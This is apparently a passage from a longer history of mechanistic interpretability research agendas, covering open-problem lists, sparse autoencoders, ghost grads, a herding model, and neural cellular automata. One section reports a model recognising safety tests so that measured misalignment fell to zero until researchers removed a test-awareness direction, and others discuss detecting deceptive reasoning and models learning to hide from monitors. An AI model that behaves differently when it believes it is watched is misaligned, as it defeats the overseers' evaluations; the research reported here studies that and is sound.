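The best-known estimate of take-up comes from a question on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on forecasts. *By 2025, percent of 200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability solved?* (2023) opened on 20 July 2023, when the trackers listed existing work on 12 of the 200 problems. The person who settled the question on 1 January 2025 counted 29, or 14.5 percent. An earlier snapshot shows a forecast of 23 percent, so the eight people who bet had been too optimistic.

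The trackers gained 12 entries in roughly the first seven months and 17 in the next seventeen, so the pace fell from nearly two a month to one. These rates are approximate, because people may have recorded some results long after finishing them.

Take-up also varied a great deal between categories. A later copy of the spreadsheet, with entries up to May 2025, gives these figures for the first three:

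| Category | Problems | With existing work |
|---|---|---|
| Toy language models | 23 | 0 |
| Circuits in real language models | 38 | 6 |
| Algorithmic tasks | 33 | 10 |

Difficulty explains much of the difference. Twelve of these 94 problems have a plain grade A. At least six of those twelve have existing work, and three more have rows that are hard to interpret. Only ten of the other 82 have existing work. None of the toy language model problems has a plain A. People mostly finished projects that Nanda expected to take days, as one would expect if the list worked mainly by making it easy to start.

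### Too low or too high

The figure of 29 could be too low because the trackers depended on people reporting their work, and researchers who had never seen the list would not have known to do so. The Coda version included work on problem 6.2 that was missing from Bailey's spreadsheet, so the spreadsheet was incomplete. In the first three categories, people had signed up for seven problems that still show no result. Four of those entries date from 2023 or 2024, and the people who made them may have given up or finished without telling Bailey.

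The denominator is also too large, because several of the 200 entries ask readers to find an interesting behaviour of their own choosing and explain it, a task that can never be completed.

The Manifold question was about problems "solved", but its rules counted any problem with existing work, so a problem could count without being solved. One entry in the spreadsheet offers what its contributor believed was a partial solution, another links to a paper that "may tackle" the problem, and a third includes preliminary work from a hackathon. Quirke's explanation of addition appears twice, once under problem 3.8 and once under a grade C problem about how larger models add. The second entry is doubtful because Quirke studied a toy model.

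These errors bias the figure in opposite directions, and nobody has checked all 200 problems against the literature, so the true share could be well above or below 14.5 percent. It is also hard to say whether 14.5 percent is good, because nobody knows how many people tried a problem and failed, and Nanda would have counted some of those failures as successes. Researchers at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, who were well placed to judge, wrote in 2024 that lists like his had been very useful to people entering the field. A tracker does not measure that benefit.

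### How quickly lists age

In July 2024, Apollo's researchers published about 45 project ideas of their own and said that many ideas on Nanda's list no longer reflected what some researchers considered the frontier. In the comments, Nanda agreed that his list was badly out of date and said he had been putting off a new version. A reader suggested that he add a warning to the old one. Nanda did so on 19 July 2024, about nineteen months after the series began. He wrote that he no longer recommended the list as a reliable source of problems worth working on, noting, for example, that it did not discuss sparse autoencoders.

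The problems remained valid, and a student can still learn a lot by working out how a model sorts numbers. But Nanda's ranking of what mattered, including the stars, had aged, and beginners could least easily replace that part with their own judgement.

Apollo's list filled the gap, opening with a long section on sparse autoencoders and related methods. But some of its questions already had answers, which appeared in the comments:

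- **The Distill network.** One idea was to use sparse autoencoders to complete the Circuits thread's attempt to understand a whole vision model. A commenter had just trained them on every layer of InceptionV1 and written a paper about the early ones.
- **Opposite features.** A sparse autoencoder records only positive amounts of a feature, so it might need two features pointing in opposite directions to represent a scale such as hot and cold. Apollo's researchers asked whether such pairs occur in language models. A commenter checked an autoencoder with about 256,000 features, trained on GPT-4, and found only 286 with a near-opposite.
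- **Starting values.** They also asked how much it helps to begin training with the autoencoder's two halves as mirror images of each other. The same commenter replied that it helped tremendously and pointed to the appendix of an existing paper.

Publishing the list was a quick way for Apollo's team to find these answers. It also suggests that even specialists in mid-2024 could not keep track of all their colleagues' work. The list records one case of work on somebody else's open problem. Apollo's researchers had experimented, perhaps independently, with an attribution penalty like the one Anthropic's team had proposed in April. They suspected that Anthropic's version measured the wrong thing, because a feature's effect on the prediction error shrinks towards zero on text that the model already predicts well.

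Priorities had changed again by early 2025. In *MATS Applications*, an invitation to prospective students, Nanda put models that reason at length before answering at the top of a new list of research directions. Companies had begun to release such models only after Apollo published its ideas. Sparse autoencoders came second, though Nanda noted that he was now less excited about them. They had been absent from lists just over two years earlier and had then dominated later ones.

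Some readers missed Nanda's warning, and at least five people added their names to Bailey's spreadsheet after he gave it, the last in May 2025. The warning appears on Nanda's posts but not in the spreadsheet's introduction, which still thanks him for building the field. A beginner who hears about the list from a friend has little reason to suspect that Nanda has stopped recommending it.

In 2022 the AI researcher Richard Ngo listed 26 projects on AI alignment, mostly blog posts or papers he wanted someone to write. *A Retrospective of Richard Ngo's 2022 List* (2026) counts at least seven as done. People had completed most of the empirical projects, but most of the conceptual ones remained open. The author thought slightly more than half of the 26 were still relevant, but that several had become obsolete as the technology changed.

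The retrospective's count of completed projects also depends heavily on its author's judgment. Ngo had wanted a list of papers for new engineers to replicate, and the retrospective's author accepted introductory courses as close enough. One of the seven completed projects was to find out whether models store human concepts in single neurons or spread them across many. The author considered it fairly settled that most are spread out. By November 2026, Cammarata and researchers at Anthropic had published the results that reopened the debate about individual neurons, a change that is hard to record in a tracker with a column for finished work.

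### A list with a supervisor

Nanda's 2025 list, unlike his 2022 list, came with an offer of supervision. He suggested the research directions to people applying to work with him through MATS, a training programme. They included comparing a model before and after further training, studying behaviour relevant to safety, and testing basic assumptions, such as whether superposition is real. The list had no grades and no tracker. Some of the questions were still simple enough for almost anyone. For example, he asked whether a model reaches the same answer if a researcher keeps the first few lines of its reasoning and has it write the rest again.

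One suggestion was to apply Anthropic's method for tracking features through training to something new. Soligo and colleagues did this in the replication they posted less than a month after applications closed. Given how soon that was, they had probably already started, and they may just have seen the same opportunity as Nanda.

Nanda reported in a later invitation, *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open*, that in three years he had mentored 50 junior researchers and supervised more than 30 papers through the programme. Seven of his former students were doing interpretability research at leading AI companies. The open list has 29 entries after two years, some of which are hackathon projects or pieces of code. Supervision looks much more productive, but the comparison is unfair to the list because Nanda selected his students from applicants and spent a lot of time on each, whereas the list took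 no more of his time once he had written it. The list may also have brought him some of those applicants.

### The review of 2025

The next major list was *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey et al., 2025), which brought together about 30 researchers from 18 organisations, including universities, non-profits and companies such as Goodfire. Apollo Research combined their views on behalf of Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic research funder. The first version appeared in January 2025, and a journal published the reviewed version that September.

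Nanda had written for a person looking for something to do next week, while Sharkey et al. wrote for people deciding what the field should do over several years, such as established researchers and funders. They grouped the problems under three broad headings: improving the methods conceptually and practically, working out how to apply them to particular goals, and addressing the field's social and political questions. A student would still have to turn one of these research directions into a project.

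The authorship also changes what a reader can infer from the review. Nanda's stars reflected one person's taste, and a beginner could write to him. Apollo's 2024 list put a researcher's name beside each idea. Sharkey et al. warned that their synthesis did not necessarily reflect the views of any individual author, so a reader can't tell which of the 30 would be excited by progress on a given problem. But the review brought together researchers from groups that had often published separately. Each author knew that the others had seen it, so it is closer to common knowledge among leading researchers than a post by one person would be.

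The review's problems are too broad to count the way Bailey did. Almost any paper that improves a sparse autoencoder makes some progress on the first heading, whether or not its authors had read the review. No tracker like Bailey's seems to exist for the review. Barez and colleagues published a survey in November 2026 with their own open problems under seven headings. They began by asking when mechanistic understanding is necessary at all, a more sceptical starting point than a list of ways to improve the methods.

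### Whether funders followed it

Schmidt Sciences, which commissioned the review, was the funder it was most likely to influence. In 2026 Schmidt Sciences invited proposals for a pilot programme in interpretability, offering between $300,000 and $1 million for projects of one to three years. Applicants had to work on detecting deceptive behaviour in language models or on steering models away from it. Their tools also had to outperform methods that do not use the model's internals, so that any success would show that interpretability had helped.

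The funding call fits the review's recommendation to apply methods to particular goals, but it is much narrower. It excluded research on better training objectives for sparse autoencoders unless applicants measured the effect on monitoring or steering, although improving the methods was the first of the review's three headings. The call does not name the review, and Nanda had asked for the same kind of test a year earlier, when he told applicants to take a real task and try to beat simpler methods in a fair comparison. By 2026 so many people wanted practical results that the call cannot be traced to any one list.

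The funder's other plans support the same conclusion. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Interpretability* describes a competition in which one set of teams tries to catch deceptive reasoning in language models without knowing in advance what to look for. *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026), a broader research agenda, treats interpretability as one possible tool among many. One of its questions is when changing a model's internal features or circuits works better than ordinary training on its behaviour. The agenda was written in consultation with experts in universities, companies and non-profits, and the review may have influenced the funder's thinking through them, but that would not show that the funder adopted the list.

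A call for proposals is a list of problems with a budget and a deadline, and it can reach people who never read a forum. Someone posted the Schmidt call on LessWrong, but UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* (2026) sent it to the university's science faculty on 25 March, two months before the deadline. A physicist or statistician there could have learned what one funder wanted from interpretability without having heard of Nanda, Bailey or the Alignment Forum. The funder promised decisions in the summer of 2026, so by December the projects it chose had existed for a few months at most.

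## The rise of sparse autoencoders and the later calls to change course

Nanda did not mention sparse autoencoders in his 2022 list, but by 2024 several large interpretability teams were spending much of their time on them. Researchers posted most of the important steps publicly, so readers can follow the idea between the forums and Anthropic's site.

A sparse autoencoder learns by minimising the error in its reconstruction x′ of a model's activity x, plus a sparsity penalty on the feature activities y:

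‖x − x′‖² + λ‖y‖₁

Suppose two neurons each have an activity of 2. The autoencoder could describe this with two features, one per neuron, each with an activity of 2. Or it could use one feature that stands for both neurons firing together, with an activity of about 2.83. Both descriptions reproduce x perfectly, but the penalty is λ times the sum of the feature activities. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.40 for the first description and 0.28 for the second, so training favours the single feature. Researchers hope that these features are concepts the model itself uses, though the formula doesn't guarantee it.

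### A forum report, a paper and Anthropic

Dictionary learning, the general method behind sparse autoencoders, was in use before they became popular. Kantamneni and Engels (2025) cite work from 2018 and 2021 that applied it to language. Interest grew after September 2022, when Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition* gave researchers a reason to look for features that neurons share.

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge took up the problem at Conjecture, an AI safety company. In December 2022 they posted *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, which opens by citing Anthropic's results as the motivation. They made artificial data from features they had chosen, so they could check whether an autoencoder found those features. An extremely simple one did, contrary to some of their expectations. They thanked Trenton Bricken, who was soon working on the same problem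 at Anthropic, for comments.

The method struggled on real models at first. In April 2023 the team reported promising results on a tiny language model in *A small update to the sparse coding interim research report*, which they called "very small and scrappy". Conjecture's code was proprietary, so other researchers rewrote the part that used artificial data and released it with *Replication Conjecture's sparse coding in toy models*. They noted that Bricken and Adam Shai had also replicated the work. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, Bricken and six colleagues discussed using dictionary learning to address superposition, so readers of the site learned that Anthropic was interested too.

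In September 2023, Cunningham and colleagues reported that autoencoder features from language models were easier to interpret than neurons. In October, Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, which broke down 512 neurons of a one-layer model into as many as 131,072 features. Anthropic's team acknowledged that the forum researchers had investigated the approach independently.

Anthropic's site helped to start the wave by publicising the problem, but outsiders published this solution first. People had been working on the method in public for ten months when *Towards Monosemanticity* came out and amplified their work. Some of the wave would have happened without that paper, since Cunningham and colleagues had already finished their own. It is harder to say what would have happened without *Toy Models of Superposition*, which the forum report cites as its starting point.

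There seems to be no published count of sparse autoencoder papers by quarter, but a few events suggest how quickly the work grew. Neel Nanda soon replicated part of *Towards Monosemanticity*. In February 2024, the researcher Joseph Bloom called sparse autoencoders a major scientific breakthrough and compared them to DNA sequencing. OpenAI researchers published a method for training very large sparse autoencoders in June, and in August Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a collection of trained autoencoders for its open Gemma 2 models. Nanda, Engels and colleagues later wrote that they had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders.

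### Ghost grads

One piece of advice on Anthropic's site, about dead features, provides a small test of how readers responded. Dead features never become active. An inactive feature receives no gradient, the signal used to adjust it during training, so it usually stays dead and wastes computing power. *Towards Monosemanticity* had resampled dead features, periodically giving them new starting values, but very large autoencoders could still end up with more than half their features dead.

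In January 2024 Adam Jermyn and Adly Templeton recommended a replacement on Anthropic's site, which they called ghost grads. At each training step, the procedure was:

1. Use the live features as normal and calculate the part of x that they fail to reconstruct.
2. Run the dead features by themselves, with an exponential function in place of the usual one, so that they produce an output and receive a gradient.
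3. Scale this output to half the length of the missing part.
4. Add a penalty for the difference between the two, scaled to the same size as the ordinary reconstruction error.

The penalty pushes dead features towards whatever the live ones fail to capture. Jermyn and Templeton reported that it left very few features dead and worked at least as well as resampling, although it roughly doubled the computation required.

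Bloom adopted the method within about a week. In *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, posted on 2 February, he released 12 autoencoders with about 25,000 features each. He had recently spent 20 hours training an autoencoder with 50,000 features, but these took about three hours. He listed ghost grads first among the changes that sped up training.

Within a day, a reader noticed a mistake in the code. Bloom had applied the exponential after the ReLU, which turns every negative number into zero. A dead feature therefore always output exp(0) = 1 and could not be trained to activate at the right times. Bloom ran more tests and found that the autoencoders were still quite good. The later layers had few dead features because he had used smaller autoencoders there. A corrected version of ghost grads did reduce dead features, but the faulty version could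 not have produced the results he had credited to it.

In February Tom Conerly reported on Anthropic's site that the team had also found a bug in its code, which had treated every feature as dead at the start of training. Removing the bug made the results worse. He added that ghost grads had been a big improvement on one-layer models but made little difference in early tests on larger ones, and that the team did not really understand when or why they helped.

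In March the team wrote on Anthropic's site that several earlier tricks no longer gave meaningful improvements, because other changes and bug fixes had superseded them. It added notes to the January and February posts saying its views on ghost grads had changed. By April, less than 1 percent of the features in Anthropic's autoencoders were dead at the end of training, so the team used neither ghost grads nor resampling.

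Google DeepMind's team tested ghost grads on models of various sizes, up to 2.8 billion parameters. In *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, Senthooran Rajamanoharan reported in April 2024 that the original version usually did worse than resampling. He traced this to the fourth step. The penalty has the same overall size however many features are dead, so a single dead feature receives a far larger push than it would if thousands shared the penalty. He multiplied the penalty by the share of features that were dead, so 10 percent dead meant a tenth of the penalty. The method then did about as well as resampling.

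This may also explain why Anthropic's bug had helped. The bug treated every feature as dead, which weakened the push on each one, but this no longer helped after Rajamanoharan's correction. His team still kept resampling as its default because it saw no compelling reason to switch.

Researchers kept using the idea after the original advice. In June 2024, Gao and colleagues described a similar penalty in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. It uses only a limited number of dead features, typically 512, and adds about 10 percent to the compute required. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) and *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) both use versions of this penalty that shrink when few features are dead, much as Rajamanoharan had proposed. Dead features are still a problem for some designs. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) reports that between 61 and 83 percent of the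 features in standard autoencoders were dead at three layers of a Qwen model without such a penalty, and almost none were dead with it.

Bloom is the only outside adopter who can be firmly dated to the period between the January advice and the March revision. A volunteer also added ghost grads to a second public code library, and other people may have tried the method without posting about it. The episode is therefore better evidence of how fast advice could spread than of how many people followed it. Corrections also spread fairly fast. By May 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) had reported that recent results found ghost grads suboptimal. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) still used a modified version by default in January 2025, but it had compared training with and without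 that version and found that it helped.

### When people rely too much on a public signal

Bloom could see for himself that training had become faster. But he had made several changes at once, and Anthropic's recommendation probably made it easier to credit the one that was not working properly. Economists call it herding when people follow a shared signal or one another at the expense of their own evidence.

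Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin gave the best-known model of how a public signal can have this effect in *Social Value of Public Information* (2002). The model was meant for central banks and financial markets, but it can also describe researchers judging a method. Suppose each researcher estimates how promising the method is on a scale from 0 to 10. They all see the same public signal, such as a post on Anthropic's site, and each also has some private evidence. The public signal has precision *a* and each researcher's private evidence has precision *b*, where precision is one divided by the variance of the errors.

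Researchers want their estimates to be close to the truth but also close to everyone else's. The number r, between 0 and 1, measures how much they care about matching the others. In equilibrium, each gives the public signal a weight of

a / (a + b(1 − r))

If a = b = 1 and nobody cares about matching others (r = 0), the weight on the public signal is 0.5. If r = 0.5, the weight rises to 0.67. A researcher who sees a public score of 8 and has private evidence for a score of 4 would then raise their estimate from 6 to 6.67, even though the public signal is no more accurate.

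This happens because everybody shares the public signal, which makes it a better guide to other people's estimates than private evidence is. If everyone else gave it a weight of 0.5, the best response would be a weight of 0.625. If they all moved to 0.625, the best response would be about 0.656, and repeating this would bring the weight closer and closer to two thirds.

Morris and Shin judged the outcome by how far estimates were from the truth. The average squared error is

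(a + b(1 − r)²) / (a + b(1 − r))²

A more precise public signal normally reduces this error, but increases it when

a < b(2r − 1)(1 − r)

This is possible only if r is above 0.5, so people must care more about matching one another than about being right. The figures below use b = 1 and r = 0.75.

| Precision of the public signal | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| 0 (no signal) | 1.00 |
| 0.125 | 1.33 |
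| 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.68 |

Everyone here follows the public signal even when it is poor, and a poor signal leaves them worse informed than having no signal. They are no worse off once the signal is half as precise as their private evidence, and they become better informed if it is more precise than that.

In a 2006 comment on the paper, Lars Svensson pointed out that the harmful condition probably rarely holds. The product (2r − 1)(1 − r) is never more than one eighth, its value at r = 0.75. Improving the public signal can therefore do harm only if it is less than an eighth as precise as each person's private evidence. Svensson thought this very unlikely for central banks, which put far more resources into forecasting than most individuals can. It also seems unlikely for Anthropic's general advice on sparse autoencoders, which drew on many more experiments than most readers could run. But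 a tip the team tested mainly on one-layer models might have been a much poorer guide for someone working on a large model.

In Morris and Shin's model, matching other people has no value to the group as a whole. But researchers who work on the same method share code and check one another's results, as Bloom's reader did within a day, so following a common signal is more useful in research than the model implies.

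The model also leaves out the benefit of having researchers work on different methods. Suppose exactly one of two methods will work, and the first has a 60 percent chance of being the one. Each researcher may sensibly choose the first, but if they all do, there is a 40 percent chance that nobody has worked on the method that succeeds. A field would usually do better with some people on each, even if everyone's estimates were accurate.

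People in the model also know how precise each signal is, whereas readers of an informal post often have to guess how reliable it is. Their private evidence is independent, but newcomers may have formed their own views by reading the same site. The model also covers only one decision. Researchers can test a signal and change their minds, though how much they learn depends on what they measure.

### Google DeepMind's negative results

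In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported on their attempt to use sparse autoencoders for the practical task of detecting harmful requests to a chatbot, even when users disguise them with a jailbreak, which is text designed to get around a model's safety training. They argued that if autoencoders were a big step forward, they should already let researchers do something that simpler methods could not.

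The team compared two kinds of probe. An ordinary linear probe gives a weight to every number in the model's internal activity, while a sparse probe uses only one or a few autoencoder features. The team expected the sparse probe to work better on unfamiliar prompts, because it would be limited to a few relevant concepts and less likely to pick up chance patterns in the training data.

They trained the probes on activity at one layer of Gemma 2 9B, using 4,046 prompts, and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets with different jailbreaks. Some prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat an alarming text in capital letters. They scored linear probes by the probability that they would rank a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so a score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

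| Probe | Familiar kinds of prompt | New kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the model's activity | 1.0 | More than 0.999 |
| One autoencoder feature | Could not fit even the training set | Below the linear probe, though close in some cases |
| About 20 autoencoder features | Nearly perfect | Distinctly worse than the linear probe |
| Linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction | About 0.002 below the ordinary linear probe | About 0.048 below it |

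The results were the opposite of what the team had predicted. Sparse probes did well on familiar prompts but transferred less well to new ones. The last row suggests that the autoencoder had lost some of the relevant information. Further training on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

The reason was unclear, but Smith and colleagues thought it was probably a mixture of three causes. "Harmful intent" may depend on so many things, including the judgement of the people who label the prompts, that no small set of features can capture it. The autoencoder may have missed some of the right features. It may also have learned features for misleading patterns as readily as for useful ones.

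Sparse autoencoders did help reveal flaws in the training data. One of the best features for separating the two training datasets responded to question marks, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. The team corrected this and similar flaws before making the comparison, so the linear probes benefited from the autoencoders too. But Kantamneni and Engels found similar flaws in their own data with simpler methods.

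Smith and colleagues acknowledged that one task would not have justified a change of direction, but other groups had reported disappointing results on related tasks. Kantamneni and Engels compared the two kinds of probe across many datasets and found that autoencoders rarely helped. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they said that promising results had misled them more than once, and that the advantage disappeared whenever they found a strong enough method to compare against. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found that autoencoders had a slight advantage in detecting biology-related misuse, but Kantamneni and Engels found that another kind of probe could often match the feature they thought responsible.

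Smith and colleagues decided to give less priority to basic research on sparse autoencoders, while keeping them as a tool. They also speculated that the field was "over-invested in them". They thought the large investment had made most sense when autoencoders looked capable of transforming the rest of interpretability, which now seemed less likely.

This is the most direct statement by insiders that the wave had gone too far, but heavy investment is not necessarily herding. Researchers may each have made a reasonable bet based on the same impressive early results. Herding is a better description if they gave too little weight to available evidence against the bet, and there is some sign that they did. Natural language processing researchers had learned by 2019 that probing results meant little without good comparisons. In October 2024 Saphra and Wiegreffe warned that many of the old criticisms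 of probes also applied to sparse autoencoders. Kantamneni and Engels relearned the importance of good comparisons through their own experiments.

### The pragmatic case and its critics

In December 2025 the same team went further. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues called on other researchers to stop treating the complete reverse-engineering of neural networks as the main goal. They recommended choosing a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, finding a test on today's models that stands in for it (a "proxy task"), and trying the simplest methods first. Nanda (2025) made the same case in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. In his interview with Wiblin earlier that year, he had said that the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead.

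Their main example came from Anthropic. When researchers there ran their usual safety tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0 percent, but this was because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's team calculated a direction in the model's activity that represented awareness of being tested, and when they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8 percent. The best version of this direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

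Nanda and colleagues thought they had made serious tactical errors in their work on sparse autoencoders. For much of 2024 they had tried to reduce the reconstruction error at a given level of sparsity, without knowing how small the error had to be for the autoencoder to be useful. They felt that in the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity* they had learned little about whether autoencoders could make any activity interpretable. They learned much more once they tried practical tasks.

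Anthropic's team had published warnings about such measures alongside its training recipes. In February 2024 it described a different sparsity penalty that improved the usual scores, often by a wide margin, but made the features much harder to interpret. Two months later, it introduced a new training recipe and said that the work had focused on lowering the loss and had not grappled with the fact that this was not the real objective. Even with these warnings available, it is easier for researchers to compete on a score than to account for its flaws. A shared measure can also mislead them for longer than a training trick can, because they use it to judge whether they are making progress.

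Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, while stressing that he was giving a personal opinion. He compared simpler methods to printing a few of a program's values to find a bug, and full understanding to using a debugger, which can reveal mistaken assumptions the programmer did not know about. He also argued that future AI systems may differ greatly from current ones, and that researchers who know why a safety method works have a better chance of noticing when it is about to fail.

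Gao also denied that ambitious work lacked good ways to measure progress. For example, researchers can disable everything outside a proposed circuit and see whether the model still performs the task. In 2022 researchers had explained one simple behaviour with more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao's team could now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But the team had trained new models to be easy to interpret, while the 2022 work studied an ordinary model, so the comparison is not quite fair.

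One commenter replied that full understanding was probably unattainable, because an AI system contains more detail than a person can hold in mind. Even answering a narrow question would require showing that nothing hidden elsewhere in the network could overturn the answer. When a researcher disables one component, others often compensate, which makes it hard to tell what each one does. But the commenter liked most of the projects Gao described and thought the two of them might not disagree much about what to do.

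Another commenter saw a limit to the pragmatic approach. If developers use an interpretability signal to correct a model, they may train it to hide what the signal detects. A deeper understanding might be more robust to this and would make it easier to fix the underlying problem. The commenter wanted people to continue both approaches and to judge ambitious research by where ten years of effort might lead, perhaps with a lot of help from AI.

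Other responses rejected the choice between the two. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* credits the pragmatic side with grounding research in real behaviour and data, but finds something missing in both visions and presents a third approach. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* acknowledges the appeal of judging interpretability tools by their effect on a chosen measure, but calls the idea "quietly broken". Nanda and colleagues had made a similar criticism of reconstruction error, and had themselves warned that researchers can optimise a proxy task until it no longer tracks the real goal.

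### Sparse autoencoders after the posts

The label spread within weeks. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists pragmatic interpretability as a separate research area. It applies the label loosely, since it includes the philosopher David Chalmers among the people associated with the area.

It is harder to tell whether many people changed what they worked on. As with the original wave, there seems to be no reliable count of papers before and after March 2025. The Google DeepMind team had recommended keeping sparse autoencoders as a tool, so researchers who continued to use them were not necessarily ignoring its advice. The team released Gemma Scope 2, a set of autoencoders and related tools for the newer Gemma 3 models, in the same month as its pragmatic manifesto.

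Anthropic also continued to use sparse autoencoders, and in June 2026 called them a valuable tool for characterising important safety behaviours in its models. Its researchers look for features that are active when a model does something worrying, and sometimes use those features to monitor other conversations. The drawback is that even a short conversation can produce thousands of feature activations, many of them about grammar or particular words.

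The fellows tried to deal with this by averaging a model's activity over a whole turn. In one test, a model wrongly said that 95 was the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The strongest features in an ordinary autoencoder concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest in the averaged version concerned incorrect answers to number puzzles. An AI judge preferred the averaged features as a full description of a turn 77 percent of the time. They were less distinctive, though. The judge picked the right turn out of ten 74 percent of the time using averaged features, compared with 95 percent using ordinary ones.

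Researchers elsewhere were still finding new uses for sparse autoencoders. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), a paper from November, applies them to medical search and includes the dead-feature penalty that grew out of ghost grads. In one setting with 9,216 features, the penalty reduced the number of dead ones from about 2,700 to about 40. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, a July survey by Sawant and Krejčí (2026), still presents sparse autoencoders as one of the field's main tools.

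Researchers also kept working on sparse autoencoders, and some tested them in the way Smith and colleagues had wanted. *Size Doesn't Matter* changes how an autoencoder scores its features and judges the change partly by how well sparse probes then perform. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a paper at ICML 2026, cites the growing number of negative results on practical tasks as a reason for its experiments. It uses artificial data with known features, as Sharkey and colleagues did in 2022. Three of the four leading designs tested recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, although they accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the data.

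The negative results therefore influenced some later research, but they came from several groups, so the effect of Google DeepMind's post cannot be separated from that of the others. The Schmidt Sciences call and Anthropic's change of priorities went in the same direction, but both could have been responses to the failed experiments rather than to Nanda's argument.

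## Attempts to build such an outlet again

Sparse autoencoders spread through outlets that interpretability researchers already read. Several groups have tried to build similar outlets for other subjects or audiences. The closest comparison with the Circuits thread is Distill's second thread, on self-organising systems, which opened on 27 August 2020. Distill's editors had planned to try the thread format twice.

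### Distill's other thread

Distill's second thread, *Thread* (2020), had the same rules as Circuits and another open Slack channel for proposals. The editors again planned to publish expert comments and hoped to bring machine learning researchers together with developmental biologists.

The thread was about neural cellular automata, which are grids of identical cells that build or recognise patterns without central control. In the version that grows pictures, each cell stores 16 numbers. Four give its colour and transparency, and the other 12 are free for storing information or passing it on. At each step, a small neural network f takes a cell's numbers and those of its neighbours and calculates a change:

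new state = old state + f(old state, neighbours' states)

Every cell uses the same f. To train f, researchers start with a single live cell, apply the rule many times and compare the resulting picture with a target, such as a lizard. They then adjust f to reduce the difference. If they sometimes start from a damaged lizard instead, the trained automaton can also repair damage.

The thread collected four articles:

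1. *Growing Neural Cellular Automata* (February 2020) grew pictures from a single cell.
2. *Self-classifying MNIST Digits* (August 2020) arranged cells in the shape of a handwritten digit and trained them to agree on which digit it was.
3. *Self-Organising Textures*, by Niklasson, Mordvintsev and colleagues (2021), produced moving textures such as bubbles, stripes and weaves.
4. *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Cellular Automata*, by Randazzo, Mordvintsev and colleagues (2021), tested whether a few hostile cells could take over the rest.

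In the last of these, Randazzo and colleagues trained hostile cells to make a whole digit classify itself as an eight. They made 10 percent of the cells hostile during training, but 1 percent was often enough afterwards. Turning the lizard red was much harder and required 60 percent. They suspected that the digit cells depended more on signals from far away. If someone turns a 1 into a 7, nothing changes around a cell near the bottom of the stroke, so it can only receive that information from other cells.

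Five people wrote the four articles: Alexander Mordvintsev, Ettore Randazzo, Eyvind Niklasson, Michael Levin and Sam Greydanus. The first three worked at Google, and Google Research's *Self Organising Systems* page tracks the wider research effort. Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, was an author from the first article onwards, so he did not join through the thread. Only Greydanus joined later, and he also wrote separately for Distill and helped to edit it. The Slack channel therefore seems to have brought in no new authors, compared with at most two for Circuits. The thread's page also lists no expert comments.

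### Nearly 400 papers without a common outlet

The last article in the thread came out on 6 May 2021, two months before Distill's hiatus. Nobody started a successor site like Anthropic's, but research on neural cellular automata continued. Lemke, Ihm and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Neural Cellular Automata*, searched three academic databases for the term up to the end of August 2026. After they removed duplicates and unsuitable items, 396 entries remained, some of which mentioned the method only in passing. They found that output had grown by roughly the same amount each year since 2020.

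Most of this growth seems to have come from outsiders. Medical imaging has become a major application. An overview by Lemke and colleagues lists nearly 30 medical papers, none of them led by the thread's authors. More than a third of these papers were led by people who also worked on the overview, so a few groups may account for much of the activity.

These researchers had practical reasons to adopt the method. Every cell uses the same small network, so the model takes up very little memory. One group successfully ran an automaton on an early Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, to outline organs in MRI scans, though it took about 30 minutes per image, compared with a few seconds on an ordinary graphics card. Another group fitted a model onto a microcontroller small enough for a swallowable camera and reduced the time per image from nine seconds to three.

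Mordvintsev and his colleagues also kept working on the subject. In July 2021, two weeks after the hiatus began, Mordvintsev, Randazzo and Niklasson (2021) offered a two-hour tutorial, *Differentiable Self-Organizing Systems*, at ALIFE, the main conference on artificial life. *Awesome Neural Cellular Automata* (dwoiwode, 2025), a public reading list, includes a paper the three published with Pietro Miotti in June 2025. Later that year, Sakana AI, the company that produced *Petri Dish Neural Cellular Automata*, presented its own work at ALIFE. The conference, which already existed, gave at least some of these researchers a place to meet.

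The field has nevertheless remained scattered. Lemke and colleagues found separate groups that overlooked one another's work because they used different names for similar methods. In one 2008 study, a grid of cells that shared a 19-parameter rule classified brain scans by majority vote. The method fits the survey's definition of a neural cellular automaton, but the researchers called it a cellular neural network, and the study appeared 12 years before Distill's digits. NLP researchers had complained of much the same problem in interpretability.

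Even researchers who reviewed the subject may not have been following the same outlets. Spitznagel and Keuper (2026) described *A New Kind of Network?* as the first systematic review of the subject. Five months later, Lemke and colleagues described theirs as the first systematic survey of recent developments, with a focus on medicine. The difference in focus may explain why both claimed to be first. But the dwoiwode reading list, which could have served as a shared reference, had only nine stars on GitHub, the site where programmers share code, several months after its creation.

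### What the two threads can show

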